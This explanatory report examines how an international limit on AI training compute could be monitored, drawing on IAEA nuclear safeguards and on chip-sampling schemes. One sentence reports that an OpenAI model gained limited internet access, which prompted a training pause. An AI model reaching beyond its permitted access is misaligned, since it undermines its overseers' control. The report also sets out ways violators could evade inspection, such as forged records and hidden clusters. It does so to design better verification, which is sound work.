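# Detection probability, latency and false alarm rates in monitoring AI compute

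## What AI compute monitoring is and which numbers describe its quality

In AI compute monitoring, an outside body checks how much computing power a company or state uses to train AI models. During training, a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each of which is a single addition or multiplication on a chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) gives a total of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025.

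Governments would want such monitoring if they agreed to stop frontier training (the training of the most capable models) and later let it resume under a cap on the number of FLOP used to train any one model. Whether anyone should rely on the cap depends on how likely the monitoring body is to detect a breach, how soon it does so, and how often it raises an alarm about someone who did nothing wrong.

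### Why anyone can count training compute

Algorithms leave few traces, because a new training method fits on a memory stick or in one researcher's head. Chips are easier to track, because somebody has to make, ship, house, power and cool them, and frontier training takes a lot of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, uses "large-scale" to mean thousands of AI chips running for several months.

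AI compute is usually measured against the H100, a data-center chip from Nvidia. An H100-equivalent is the amount of other hardware that matches one H100. Scher and colleagues put the cost of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so ten thousand would have cost around $300 million, excluding the building. A cluster of that size draws about 10 megawatts continuously, and the electricity ends up as heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the cooling equipment needed to remove this heat looks odd on such a small building.

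The supply chain is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced fabrication. Inspectors at a fairly small number of sites could, in principle, count every new AI chip in the world. A more drastic proposal from October 2026 relies on the same concentration. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a Nautilus article by two of the people behind the proposal, describes a period of about ten years in which factories would make only chips that run existing models and are of no practical use for training new ones.

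A count of operations doesn't directly measure how dangerous a model is, and the capability that a given count can produce changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that holds, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now will achieve what would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Monitoring can establish whether a run stayed below the limit, but Baker and colleagues stress that judging whether the limit was low enough requires a separate analysis.

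### What a training limit would look like

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a full treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would require neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. DeepSeek-R1's training used about four times the proposed limit. The drafters deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they would rather be too strict than too lenient.

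Other proposals allow far more. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a cap. These four are the MIRI draft and three proposals from 2025: Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Approval, licence or monitoring from | Rules on the size of a cluster |
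|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for further training of an existing model | 10²² FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | licence from 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100s), ban above 10¹⁹ (about 10,000) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | licence from 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s), ban above 10²⁰ (about 100,000) |

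The chip counts in brackets put an H100 at 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly its peak in 16-bit arithmetic.

The loosest cap is a thousand times higher than the strictest, which completely changes the monitoring job. A cluster of 10,000 H100s training at 40% of peak speed, a fairly ordinary rate, performs 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, 10²⁵ in a month and 10²⁷ in eight years. To break a cap within one year at the same rate, a violator would need about 80 chips for the 10²⁴ cap and about 80,000 for the 10²⁷ cap.

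What would follow a halt is less clear. Scher and colleagues leave open the exact terms for lifting their restrictions, but they suggest some conditions, including a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and a globally monitored development project. A relaxed regime would most likely keep the same tiers but raise their compute thresholds, so that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, say, moves from the banned range into the licensed one. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "pacing" for the general aim of controlling when AIs above a given capability level appear.

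All of this is still hypothetical. At the start of December 2026, there is no binding international limit on AI training, and no international body is responsible for monitoring one. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue is meant to "exchange views", according to both governments' texts as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the same summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Six other states and ten companies signed a safety pledge called the Paris call, but BetaKit's *Government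 of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that neither the United States nor China joined and that the pledge's enforcement is unclear.

The companies' pauses were voluntary and short. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after one of them gained limited internet access, and resumed 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic has moved the start of its next large training run from November to January 2027 but is continuing smaller internal research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). To pass a binding American law, Congress would probably have to override a presidential veto, which takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI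 disaster*, thinks this would be hard at present levels of concern.

### Three ways to break a limit

A developer can run the forbidden training inside a declared cluster, a group of chips that it has reported to the monitoring body, and pass the work off as something else, such as serving customers. A buyer or a middleman can divert new chips on their way from the factory, before anyone registers them. Or somebody can train on an undeclared cluster, which is large enough to fall under the reporting duty but which its owner has never reported. (A state can also leave the agreement and train in the open. That calls for sanctions or worse, but hardly for detection.)

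Koopmanschap and Barten base their whole analysis on this division because each route leaves different evidence. Inside a declared cluster, inspectors can read power meters, tap the network or rerun a sample of the declared work. To detect diversion, they need chip registers and access to the factories. To find undeclared clusters, they depend on satellite images, electricity records, informants and intelligence services. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared clusters to fail first as the threshold falls, because a small site looks like any other building.

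That matters because a violator can choose which clusters to use. Suppose monitoring would catch 95% of forbidden runs in declared clusters and 30% in undeclared ones. Anyone who can hide a cluster will do so and face the 30%, so the average of the two figures does not describe their chance of being caught. Lifland (2026) makes this point about company rules in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, which says that the standard way to evade almost any restriction is to do the prohibited thing on compute that nobody monitors effectively.

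The routes are also connected, because an undeclared cluster needs chips, which come either from stocks that predate the agreement or from diversion. If registers catch 95% of diversions and the two chances of detection are independent, a violator who has to divert chips and then hide them escapes both checks only 3.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.7). A violator with old stock faces only the second check and escapes 70% of the time. If the tracking of new chips were perfect, the search for undeclared clusters would be needed only in the first years of an agreement.

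### Hits, misses and the clock

Every monitoring method consists of tests. A test turns a measurement, such as a power reading or a chip count, into an alarm or no alarm. The monitored party has either broken the limit or kept to it, so each test has four possible outcomes.

| | The party broke the limit | The party complied |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| No alarm | Miss | Correct clearance |

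The probabilities run down the columns. If a test gives an alarm for 90% of violators, it misses the other 10%. The false alarm probability is the chance that one test of a compliant party gives an alarm, and the remainder is the chance of a correct clearance. The 90% by itself is no achievement: a device that always sounds the alarm catches every violator, and flags everybody else too. So a hit rate means little until the false alarm probability stands beside it. (A false alarm is also some way short of a false accusation, a formal charge against a party that complied, because an investigation comes in between.)

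The table has no clock in it, and a hit can come too late to be of use. Detection latency is the time from the first act of a violation to the moment the monitoring body knows of it. Write L for that time, and let L be infinite if the body never finds out. The detection probability of a monitoring system, as distinct from the hit rate of a single test, is then

D(s, T) = P(L ≤ T | a violation of size s)

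or in words, the chance that the body learns of a violation of size s within a time T of its start. Both s and T have to be there, as a small invented case shows.

In a simple example, ten data centers have each declared 10,000 H100s. Once a month, on a random day, inspectors visit one of the ten, chosen at random. They have a 90% chance of recognising a forbidden run that is in progress there, but find nothing if the run has finished. If one of the ten has a forbidden run in progress on the day of a visit, the probability that the inspectors catch it is therefore 1/10 × 9/10, or 9%.

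This system's detection probability depends on the size of the training run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes three days. The visit has to fall within those three days out of thirty, so the detection probability is 0.9%. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes the whole month, which raises it to 9%. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes ten months, so inspectors get ten tries, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61%. An official could truthfully report any of these three figures for the same inspection system.

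The probability of detection depends as much on the period it covers as on the size of the run. For the ten-month run, the chance of detection is 9% within one month and 25% within three, and it passes 50% only in the eighth month. The 61% figure for the full ten months includes discoveries in the last week, when the model is nearly finished. False alarms also add up over time. If each visit to a compliant site has a 2% chance of raising an alarm, a year of monthly visits has a 22% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

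*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log what their chips are doing and that auditors check the logs. It argues that extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. That figure is an error in accounting for compute, so it doesn't imply a 94% chance of catching a violation. The error may well be small enough for the paper's purpose, since its example has a company cutting the share of compute that goes into making its models more capable from 66% to 20%. It may be too large for enforcing a training limit, depending on where the limit is set. If the error means 6% of all the compute at a company with a million H100-equivalents, then 60,000 H100-equivalents are unaccounted for. At the speed assumed above, they would take half a day to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and about sixteen months to perform 10²⁷.

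A training limit therefore also needs a threshold for the smallest violation that the monitoring must find, called the significant violation, and a deadline for finding it. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used both for nuclear material.

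## How nuclear arms control put numbers on timely detection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors to civilian nuclear plants to check that governments are not taking material from them to make bombs. It calls this work safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member state without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA's model agreement for these safeguards gives the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". It does not define "timely" or "significant".

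That question went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of outside experts that the IAEA set up in 1975. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that the panel decided the significant quantity, detection time, detection probability and false alarm probability needed numbers. The panel proposed values for them in 1977. The first three correspond to s, T and D in the formula D(s, T) above.

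SAGSI offered its values as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such. The IAEA (1983) explained in its booklet *IAEA Safeguards* that nobody can deduce such numbers from physics alone, because they also depend on policy. The latest edition of the *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) still gives the same quantities for bomb material.

### Eight kilograms within a month

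A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is enough to contain 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235, which makes up at least 20% of such uranium and 0.7% of natural uranium. These weights match estimates in a 1967 United Nations report. They allow for losses in manufacture, so they exceed the minimum needed for a chain reaction.

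The deadline for detection came from a worst-case estimate of conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate assumes that the state has already built the workshops, rehearsed with dummy parts and finished the rest of the weapon. SAGSI advised a detection time of the same order of magnitude as the conversion time, which the IAEA took to mean a factor of one to three.

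The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 glossary, and the deadlines from the earlier edition that Cochran quotes.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | one month |
| The same, in unused fuel or chemical compounds | same | 1–3 weeks | one month |
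| The same, in fuel that has been in a reactor | same | 1–3 months | three months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | one year |

A month is three times ten days, so the deadline for metal is barely within the permitted factor. In 1983 the IAEA was still aiming for two to three weeks. A much shorter deadline would have conflicted with how these plants operate. To take a full inventory, the operator has to stop the process, clean out the equipment and, ideally, convert the contents into a form that can be measured accurately. That often takes more than ten days, so a plant that did it every ten days would have no time left for production. The IAEA put the practical maximum at four such shutdowns a year, and most operators were reluctant to accept more than one or two. Between shutdowns, inspectors rely on partial inventories, seals and cameras.

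In 1983, the IAEA aimed for a 90–95% chance of detection and a false alarm probability below 5%. It used the 5% figure only to work out how many samples inspectors should take. Because inspectors follow up every discrepancy and look for innocent explanations, the chance of wrongly concluding that material is missing is far lower than 5%. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives 1% as an example of a suitable false alarm probability and lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common detection probabilities for sampling.

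### Why a large plant could lose 250 kilograms

Inspectors can count the fuel in a reactor, because it comes in solid assemblies. In a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, they are dealing with liquids, powders and waste in a maze of tanks and pipes. There they depend on material accounting, which resembles the audit of a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

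In such a plant the result is almost never zero, even if nobody has taken anything, because every weighing and every chemical analysis has an error. Suppose that the combined error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If nothing is missing, the result scatters around zero. Inspectors who accept a 5% false alarm probability will sound the alarm at 1.645σ, because a compliant plant exceeds that value 5% of the time. If somebody removes an amount M, the result scatters around M instead. For it to exceed the alarm level 95% of the time, M has to be another 1.645σ higher. The smallest loss that inspectors can find with 95% probability is therefore

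M = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

The detectable loss in kilograms depends on the size of the plant. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. The glossary's standard error for plutonium reprocessing, which dates from the 1970s, is 1%, so σ is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, and 3.3σ is about 263 kg. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) puts the detectable loss for a plant of this size at 246 kg, which would fit a throughput closer to 7,500 kg. On either figure, more than thirty bombs' worth of plutonium would have to disappear before the accounts gave a 95% chance of an alarm.

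Smaller losses are much harder to find. With σ at 80 kg and the alarm at 1.645σ, the chances are:

| Plutonium removed during the year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| none | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

Taking enough material for one bomb raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 6%, so the accounts are nearly useless for detecting it. Detecting a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability would require a σ of 2.4 kg, which is 0.03% of the throughput and less than one-thirtieth of the standard value.

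The obvious remedy is to take inventory more often. In one week the plant handles about 150 kg of plutonium, so a 1% error is 1.5 kg and 3.3σ is about 5 kg (ignoring errors in measuring the plutonium already inside the equipment). Marvin Miller of MIT showed in 1990 that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of one significant quantity, as Kuperman and colleagues report. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so the operator would have to measure the plutonium while the process is running. One system that does this at Rokkasho has an uncertainty of 6%.

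Weekly tests also bring more false alarms. If each has a 5% false alarm rate, a compliant plant would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year of 52 tests. Someone who removed 150 grams a week would shift each result by only a tenth of a standard deviation, yet collect a bomb's worth within the year. Inspectors can add up the weekly results to look for a trend, which averages out random errors but not consistent ones, such as those from a scale that always reads slightly low.

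A gap of this kind occurred at a Japanese fuel factory in Tokai, where plutonium powder stuck to the inside of the sealed cabinets in which staff handled it. By 1994 the accounts were 69 kg short. Instruments could measure the stuck powder in place, but the overall uncertainty was about 15%, or more than 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that a significant quantity (8 kg) was gone. It wanted the operator to cut the cabinets open, and the operator resisted until an advocacy group made the shortfall public. Two years and $100 million later, the gap was below 10 kg but still above 8 kg.

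The British reprocessing plant THORP provides something close to an experiment in detection, because plutonium really did leave the process there. A broken pipe leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium inside the building, and nobody noticed for about eight months. Euratom, the European nuclear authority that inspected the plant, aimed to detect a loss of 8 kg within a month, as did the IAEA. The plant's accounting staff did find the first sign of the leak, while several safety detectors were out of order. Kuperman and colleagues conclude from these and other cases that even advanced safeguards fall far short of their stated goals. None of the cases involved a proven diversion, so we can learn from them about slow and uncertain accounting, but little about how often states cheat.

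### Too loose and too strict

Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, thinks the significant quantities are about eight times too high. By the NRDC's estimates, a skilled designer could make a small weapon with 1 kg of plutonium, and even an unskilled one would need only 6 kg for a 20-kiloton weapon. The values are also inconsistent with each other. Under the IAEA's rule for uranium that is not yet highly enriched, 375 kg of uranium enriched to 20% is one significant quantity. Enriching it further produces about 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which is three significant quantities.

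Cochran objects less to the conversion times. American enrichment plants produced the last uranium for the Hiroshima bomb less than two weeks before the final parts left for the Pacific, and he calculates that Los Alamos made those parts in nine days or less. He therefore finds the IAEA's estimate of 7 to 10 days reasonable. But a one-month deadline for detection makes no sense to him, since the bomb parts could be ready nearly three weeks before the alarm. Shortening the deadline to ten days would not solve the problem either, because inspectors could not even finish their report and get it through the IAEA's board to the UN Security Council in that time, let alone wait for diplomatic pressure to work.

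Kuperman and colleagues object to how the IAEA responded when it found that it could not reach a 90–95% detection probability for one significant quantity at large plants. It adopted a relaxed goal based on what existing instruments could detect, rather than on what they would need to detect to stop a bomb.

The IAEA had already defended relaxed goals in its 1983 booklet. It argued that a target nobody could technically achieve would be unreasonable, and that a goal of several significant quantities still leaves some chance of detecting a smaller loss. At a few plants handling low-enriched uranium, it had set the goal at up to five significant quantities. For those plants, it could point out that a state would still have to enrich the uranium further or put it through a reactor, which gives inspectors another chance to detect the diversion. The IAEA also considered a sudden large diversion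 unlikely, because a state in a hurry can legally leave the treaty on three months' notice.

The point about further processing holds for low-enriched uranium but not for separated plutonium, which can be made into bomb parts within weeks. For plutonium plants, the IAEA relies on additional measures such as seals, cameras and continuous inspection. These probably improve the odds of detection a good deal, but nobody can say by how much. The 90–95% figure applies only to the accounting, and the IAEA acknowledged in the same booklet that it had no method for calculating the overall detection probability at a plant that uses both accounting and surveillance.

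The IAEA was also short of money. In 1981 it carried out 54% of the routine inspection work it had agreed with states. *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (Roberts, 2012) reports that the number of significant quantities under safeguards grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while inspection days stayed roughly constant. The paper finds that the agency rarely met its timeliness goals overall. More worryingly, the agency appeared to be meeting those goals, at least formally, in the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity, yet it detected a violation in only one of them, North Korea.

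### From single plants to whole states

An inspectorate could meet these goals and still miss a violation, because the goals covered only what states had declared. In 1983 the IAEA had no right to search a country for unreported facilities, and it trusted that national intelligence services would probably notice any significant one. The booklet described Iraq as abiding by its safeguards obligations. Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light in the early 1990s.

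The IAEA responded with a reform programme in 1993 and a model Additional Protocol in 1997, a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. In the early 2000s it began writing a separate safeguards plan for each state. Its analysts map the routes that state could take to obtain one significant quantity, such as taking used fuel from a declared reactor and turning it into plutonium metal at a secret site. They then set targets for the steps on each route. According to the IAEA's glossary, a target can be a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. The glossary no longer lists the deadlines of a month, three months and a year among its safeguards concepts. Detection time now means the time available to detect a step before the state completes the route.

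Looking at the whole state makes sense because a secret reprocessing plant needs fuel from somewhere, and every step is another chance to detect it. This approach has also allowed the IAEA to inspect some declared plants less intensively in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. Kuperman and colleagues object to this reduction because it assumes that the IAEA can find every secret facility. Roberts worries that the approach could be unfair, since a rich country with an experienced bureaucracy will file complete reports, while a poor one may leave gaps out of inexperience.

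Whether the bargain is a good one depends on the probability of finding a secret facility, which nobody knows. Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, call estimating it an unsolved task. They need the number for a model that calculates a state's chance of escaping detection on a route by multiplying its chances of escaping at each step. The accounts provide such figures for declared plants. Listner and colleagues discuss four methods for undeclared ones, but none makes much progress toward an estimate.

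The simplest way to estimate the chance of finding a secret plant is by analogy with declared plants. If the full set of safeguards detects 90% of diversions at declared plants, analysts assume that the full set of searches would find 90% of secret plants, and that half the searches would find 45%. Listner and colleagues concede that these figures are nearly impossible to validate. A Bayesian calculation is more defensible. Analysts list the signs that a secret plant would give off, estimate how likely each sign is with and without a plant, and calculate how probable a plant is given the signs they have seen. But they have to start from a prior probability that the state is cheating, and giving every state the same prior is fair but hardly realistic.

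Another method estimates the detection probability from past cases. One of Roberts's four cases was detected, which would put the probability at 25%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 81%. The estimate is also probably too high, because the count leaves out violations that nobody ever discovered. The last method splits intelligence work into five stages, from planning to passing on the results, and estimates how often each one fails. If every stage has a 10% chance of losing the evidence, the whole process misses 41% of violations (1 − 0.9⁵). This method is useful for finding the weakest stage, but someone still has to guess each stage's failure rate.

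The IAEA seems to be avoiding the question. Arno (2022), in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, reports that, judging by the agency's presentations, its targets for undeclared activities would specify how often it carries out particular analyses and, where possible, field visits. An inspectorate can meet such targets every year without knowing whether its analyses would detect undeclared activities.

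### Detection in time to respond

The United States judged its treaties with the Soviet Union by a standard called effective verification. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser in the Reagan administration, explained it in the Senate's 1988 hearings on the INF Treaty, which abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Under this standard, the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant Soviet violation in time to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit.

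Nitze's definition gives no percentage, and the smallest violation worth finding depends on the military balance. Between two countries with thousands of warheads each, a handful of hidden missiles changes little. The IAEA made a similar point in 1983, when it said that one significant quantity could matter a great deal in some countries and hardly at all in a state that already has nuclear weapons. The weakness of Nitze's definition is that politicians can keep arguing about what is militarily significant, whereas the IAEA's threshold of 8 kg of plutonium is a fixed amount.

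On timing, though, the American standard is the stricter one. Let V be the time from the first act of a violation until it pays off, and R the time that other states need to respond. Detection then has to come within

T = V − R

The IAEA's rule set the detection time T at one to three times V, the time needed to turn material into a weapon, and left out the response time R. Once R is counted, a V of ten days and an R of several months make T negative, so no inspection can be timely. This is Cochran's complaint about diplomacy expressed as a formula. The only solution is to lengthen V by keeping states away from material that they can turn into a weapon within days. Kuperman and colleagues come close to this position when they advise against building more reprocessing plants until safeguards can meet their goals. For a limit on AI training, V is the duration of the violation, which ends when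 the model is finished.

### What carries over to chips

Chips are far easier to account for than plutonium, because they come as separate objects that inspectors can count. Where inspectors deal in whole items, the glossary's expected value for material unaccounted for is zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. With σ at zero, 3.3σ is zero as well. The IAEA already benefits from this at research reactors, where inspectors look for a single missing fuel assembly. It normally contains no more than 400 grams of highly enriched uranium, a small fraction of the 25 kg that count as significant. In the same way, a full count of a declared cluster of 10,000 chips would reveal the loss of one. (If inspectors only check a sample, some chance of missing it returns.)

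The ways to cheat a count of nuclear material also apply to chips. The IAEA has to account for dummy fuel assemblies, and data center inspectors would likewise need to confirm that each object in a rack is a working chip of the declared type. States can borrow material from another site during an inspection, and chips are easier to move than reactor fuel. An operator can also use unverified discards to make the accounts balance, according to the glossary. Chips wear out, so an owner who reports a thousand of them as scrapped should have to show inspectors the remains.

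Even a perfect count of chips can't show what they have been computing. Diverted plutonium leaves a lasting gap in the inventory, but a cluster still has all its chips after spending three days on a forbidden training run. To detect that run through accounting, inspectors would have to account for computation, which reintroduces measurement error. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If the account of that total has a standard deviation of 1%, 3.3σ is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. As at Rokkasho, a small percentage of a large throughput exceeds the amount that matters. The error would be irrelevant for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, because the cluster would need eight years to reach it.

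A significant quantity for compute would also be less stable than the one for plutonium, which has been eight kilograms since 1977. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a monitoring body that set the quantity at 10²⁴ FLOP today would have to lower it to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in five years to cover the same capability.

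The IAEA accepted the risk that a state could, in theory, take less than one significant quantity from each of many plants and combine the material. It thought this would be unattractive to a state because it would involve many installations and their staff, and it judged that the inspections needed to rule it out would be politically unacceptable. Small thresholds for AI chips raise the same problem, and the numbers are less reassuring. About 80 H100s are enough to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, if they can train together efficiently. That is five groups of 16, the largest group that MIRI's draft would allow outside monitored facilities.

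## Finding a forbidden training run inside a declared data center

After inspectors count the chips in a declared cluster, they still have to find out what those chips compute. They can't follow every operation of 10,000 chips, so they would have to check a random sample of the work.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose that a share f of the work in a cluster is forbidden and that inspectors pick n pieces of work at random. A piece might be one chip, one hour of a chip's time or one entry in a log. Suppose also, for the moment, that inspectors recognise forbidden work whenever they look at it. Each pick lands on permitted work with probability 1 − f, and all n picks do so with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The detection probability is therefore

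D = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For 95% detection, (1 − f)ⁿ has to fall to 5%, which takes n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) samples. That is 29 samples if 10% of the work is forbidden, 299 if 1% is and 2,995 if 0.1% is, or roughly 3/f in each case. The number of samples does not depend on the size of the cluster, just as an opinion poll needs about as many people in a large country as in a small one.

This version allows inspectors to pick the same chip twice. If they choose n different chips out of N, and K of the N took part in the forbidden run, the exact formula is

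D = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a.

| Chips in the cluster | Chips that took part | Chips to check for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 9,500 |

In the first three rows, 1% of the chips were used in the forbidden run, and the exact formula reduces the number of chips to check only slightly unless the cluster is small. In the last row, only one chip in 10,000 was used, and inspectors might as well check them all. This last case doesn't apply to large training runs, which need many more chips.

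Randomly sampling the work itself can find forbidden runs that accounting would miss, because accounting has to detect them as a small difference between two large totals. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 0.8% of what 10,000 H100s compute in a year, so about 375 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding it. The number of checks needed grows with the owner's stock of chips, because the same run is a smaller share of the work. Finding it among the work of a million H100s would take a hundred times as many checks.

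Inspectors also sometimes fail to recognise forbidden work in the samples they check. If they recognise it only half the time, f in the first formula becomes f/2 and the number of samples needed roughly doubles.

### Sampling the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could use such sampling to enforce a training limit. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) At random moments, on average once every ten days, a chip's firmware, the basic software built into it, copies the model weights in the chip's memory and computes a hash of them, a short fingerprint that in practice no other data will match. The chip's owner stores the weights, while the hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the inspectors trust. The owner must also keep a record of every training run, including the data in the order it was used, the settings and some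 intermediate versions of the model.

Inspectors then draw chips at random from a register. For each chip, they check the serial number, look for signs of tampering and ask the owner for the training record behind every fingerprint. The record gives the total compute of the run, so inspecting one chip can expose a violation that involved thousands. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor would.

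The number of chips to inspect follows from the first formula. Say that the run occupies k of the owner's N chips. A chip that took part is only evidence if it recorded a fingerprint. At g fingerprints a day, the chance of at least one in M days is 1 − e^(−gM), or 95% for one every ten days over a month. The share of chips that would give the run away is then

f = (k/N) × (1 − e^(−gM))

and the number of chips to inspect every M days is

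n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − f) × M/T

where T is the length of the run in days. The factor M/T is there because a run that lasts several months passes through several rounds of inspection. For the same reason, a violator gains almost nothing by using fewer chips for longer: Shavit puts the improvement in the chance of escape at less than 5%.

The table gives Shavit's results for a 90% chance of detecting a run that takes 30 days on H100s at full speed. A dash means the owner has too few chips to finish in that time.

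| Size of the run | Inspections a year, owner of 1,000 chips | Owner of 100,000 chips | Owner of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | – | – | 58 |

For the strictest proposed cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, the formula gives about 7,600 inspections a year for an owner of 100,000 H100s, though each could be short. Shavit estimates that finding runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, in a future stock of 10 million chips three times as fast as the H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 2,300 inspectors.

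A fingerprint from the first 10²⁴ FLOP of a run is not evidence of a violation, because the owner could have stopped there and stayed within the limit. Only later fingerprints are, so the stated probability holds only for runs of at least twice the limit. Inspectors can correct for this by planning their inspections to detect runs of half the legal size, which requires about twice as many inspections. They would still learn of the run up to a month after it had finished, unless they planned for even smaller runs.

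### Re-running a sample of the declared work

The scheme works only if inspectors can tell a genuine training record from an invented one. Repeating the whole run to see whether the same model comes out would take as much compute as the original, so Shavit borrows a method for proving who trained a model. The owner saves the model at regular intervals, and inspectors pick some of these intervals at random. For each one, they start from the version saved at the beginning, repeat the training on the recorded data and compare the result with the next saved version. The two never match exactly because of small irregularities in the hardware, so inspectors accept any result within a set distance.

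How much inspectors must re-run depends again on the share of the record that is false. If 100 of a record's 1,000 intervals are false, re-running 29 gives a 95% chance of hitting a false one and uses about 3% of the original compute. If only 10 are false, inspectors must re-run 258 for the same chance, or about a quarter of the run. Shavit thinks companies would accept an overhead of 1% far more readily than one of 20%.

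The comparison itself is the weaker part. Other researchers have forged records that passed the original version of the test, and a violator would be better equipped than those researchers because it would know the true record and might spend more compute on the forgery than on the training. Shavit leaves a provably secure test as an open problem. Until one exists, it helps to require the owner to hand over a fingerprint of the record before learning which tests the inspectors will apply, and to keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does. To protect trade secrets, the re-runs would take place on a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection.

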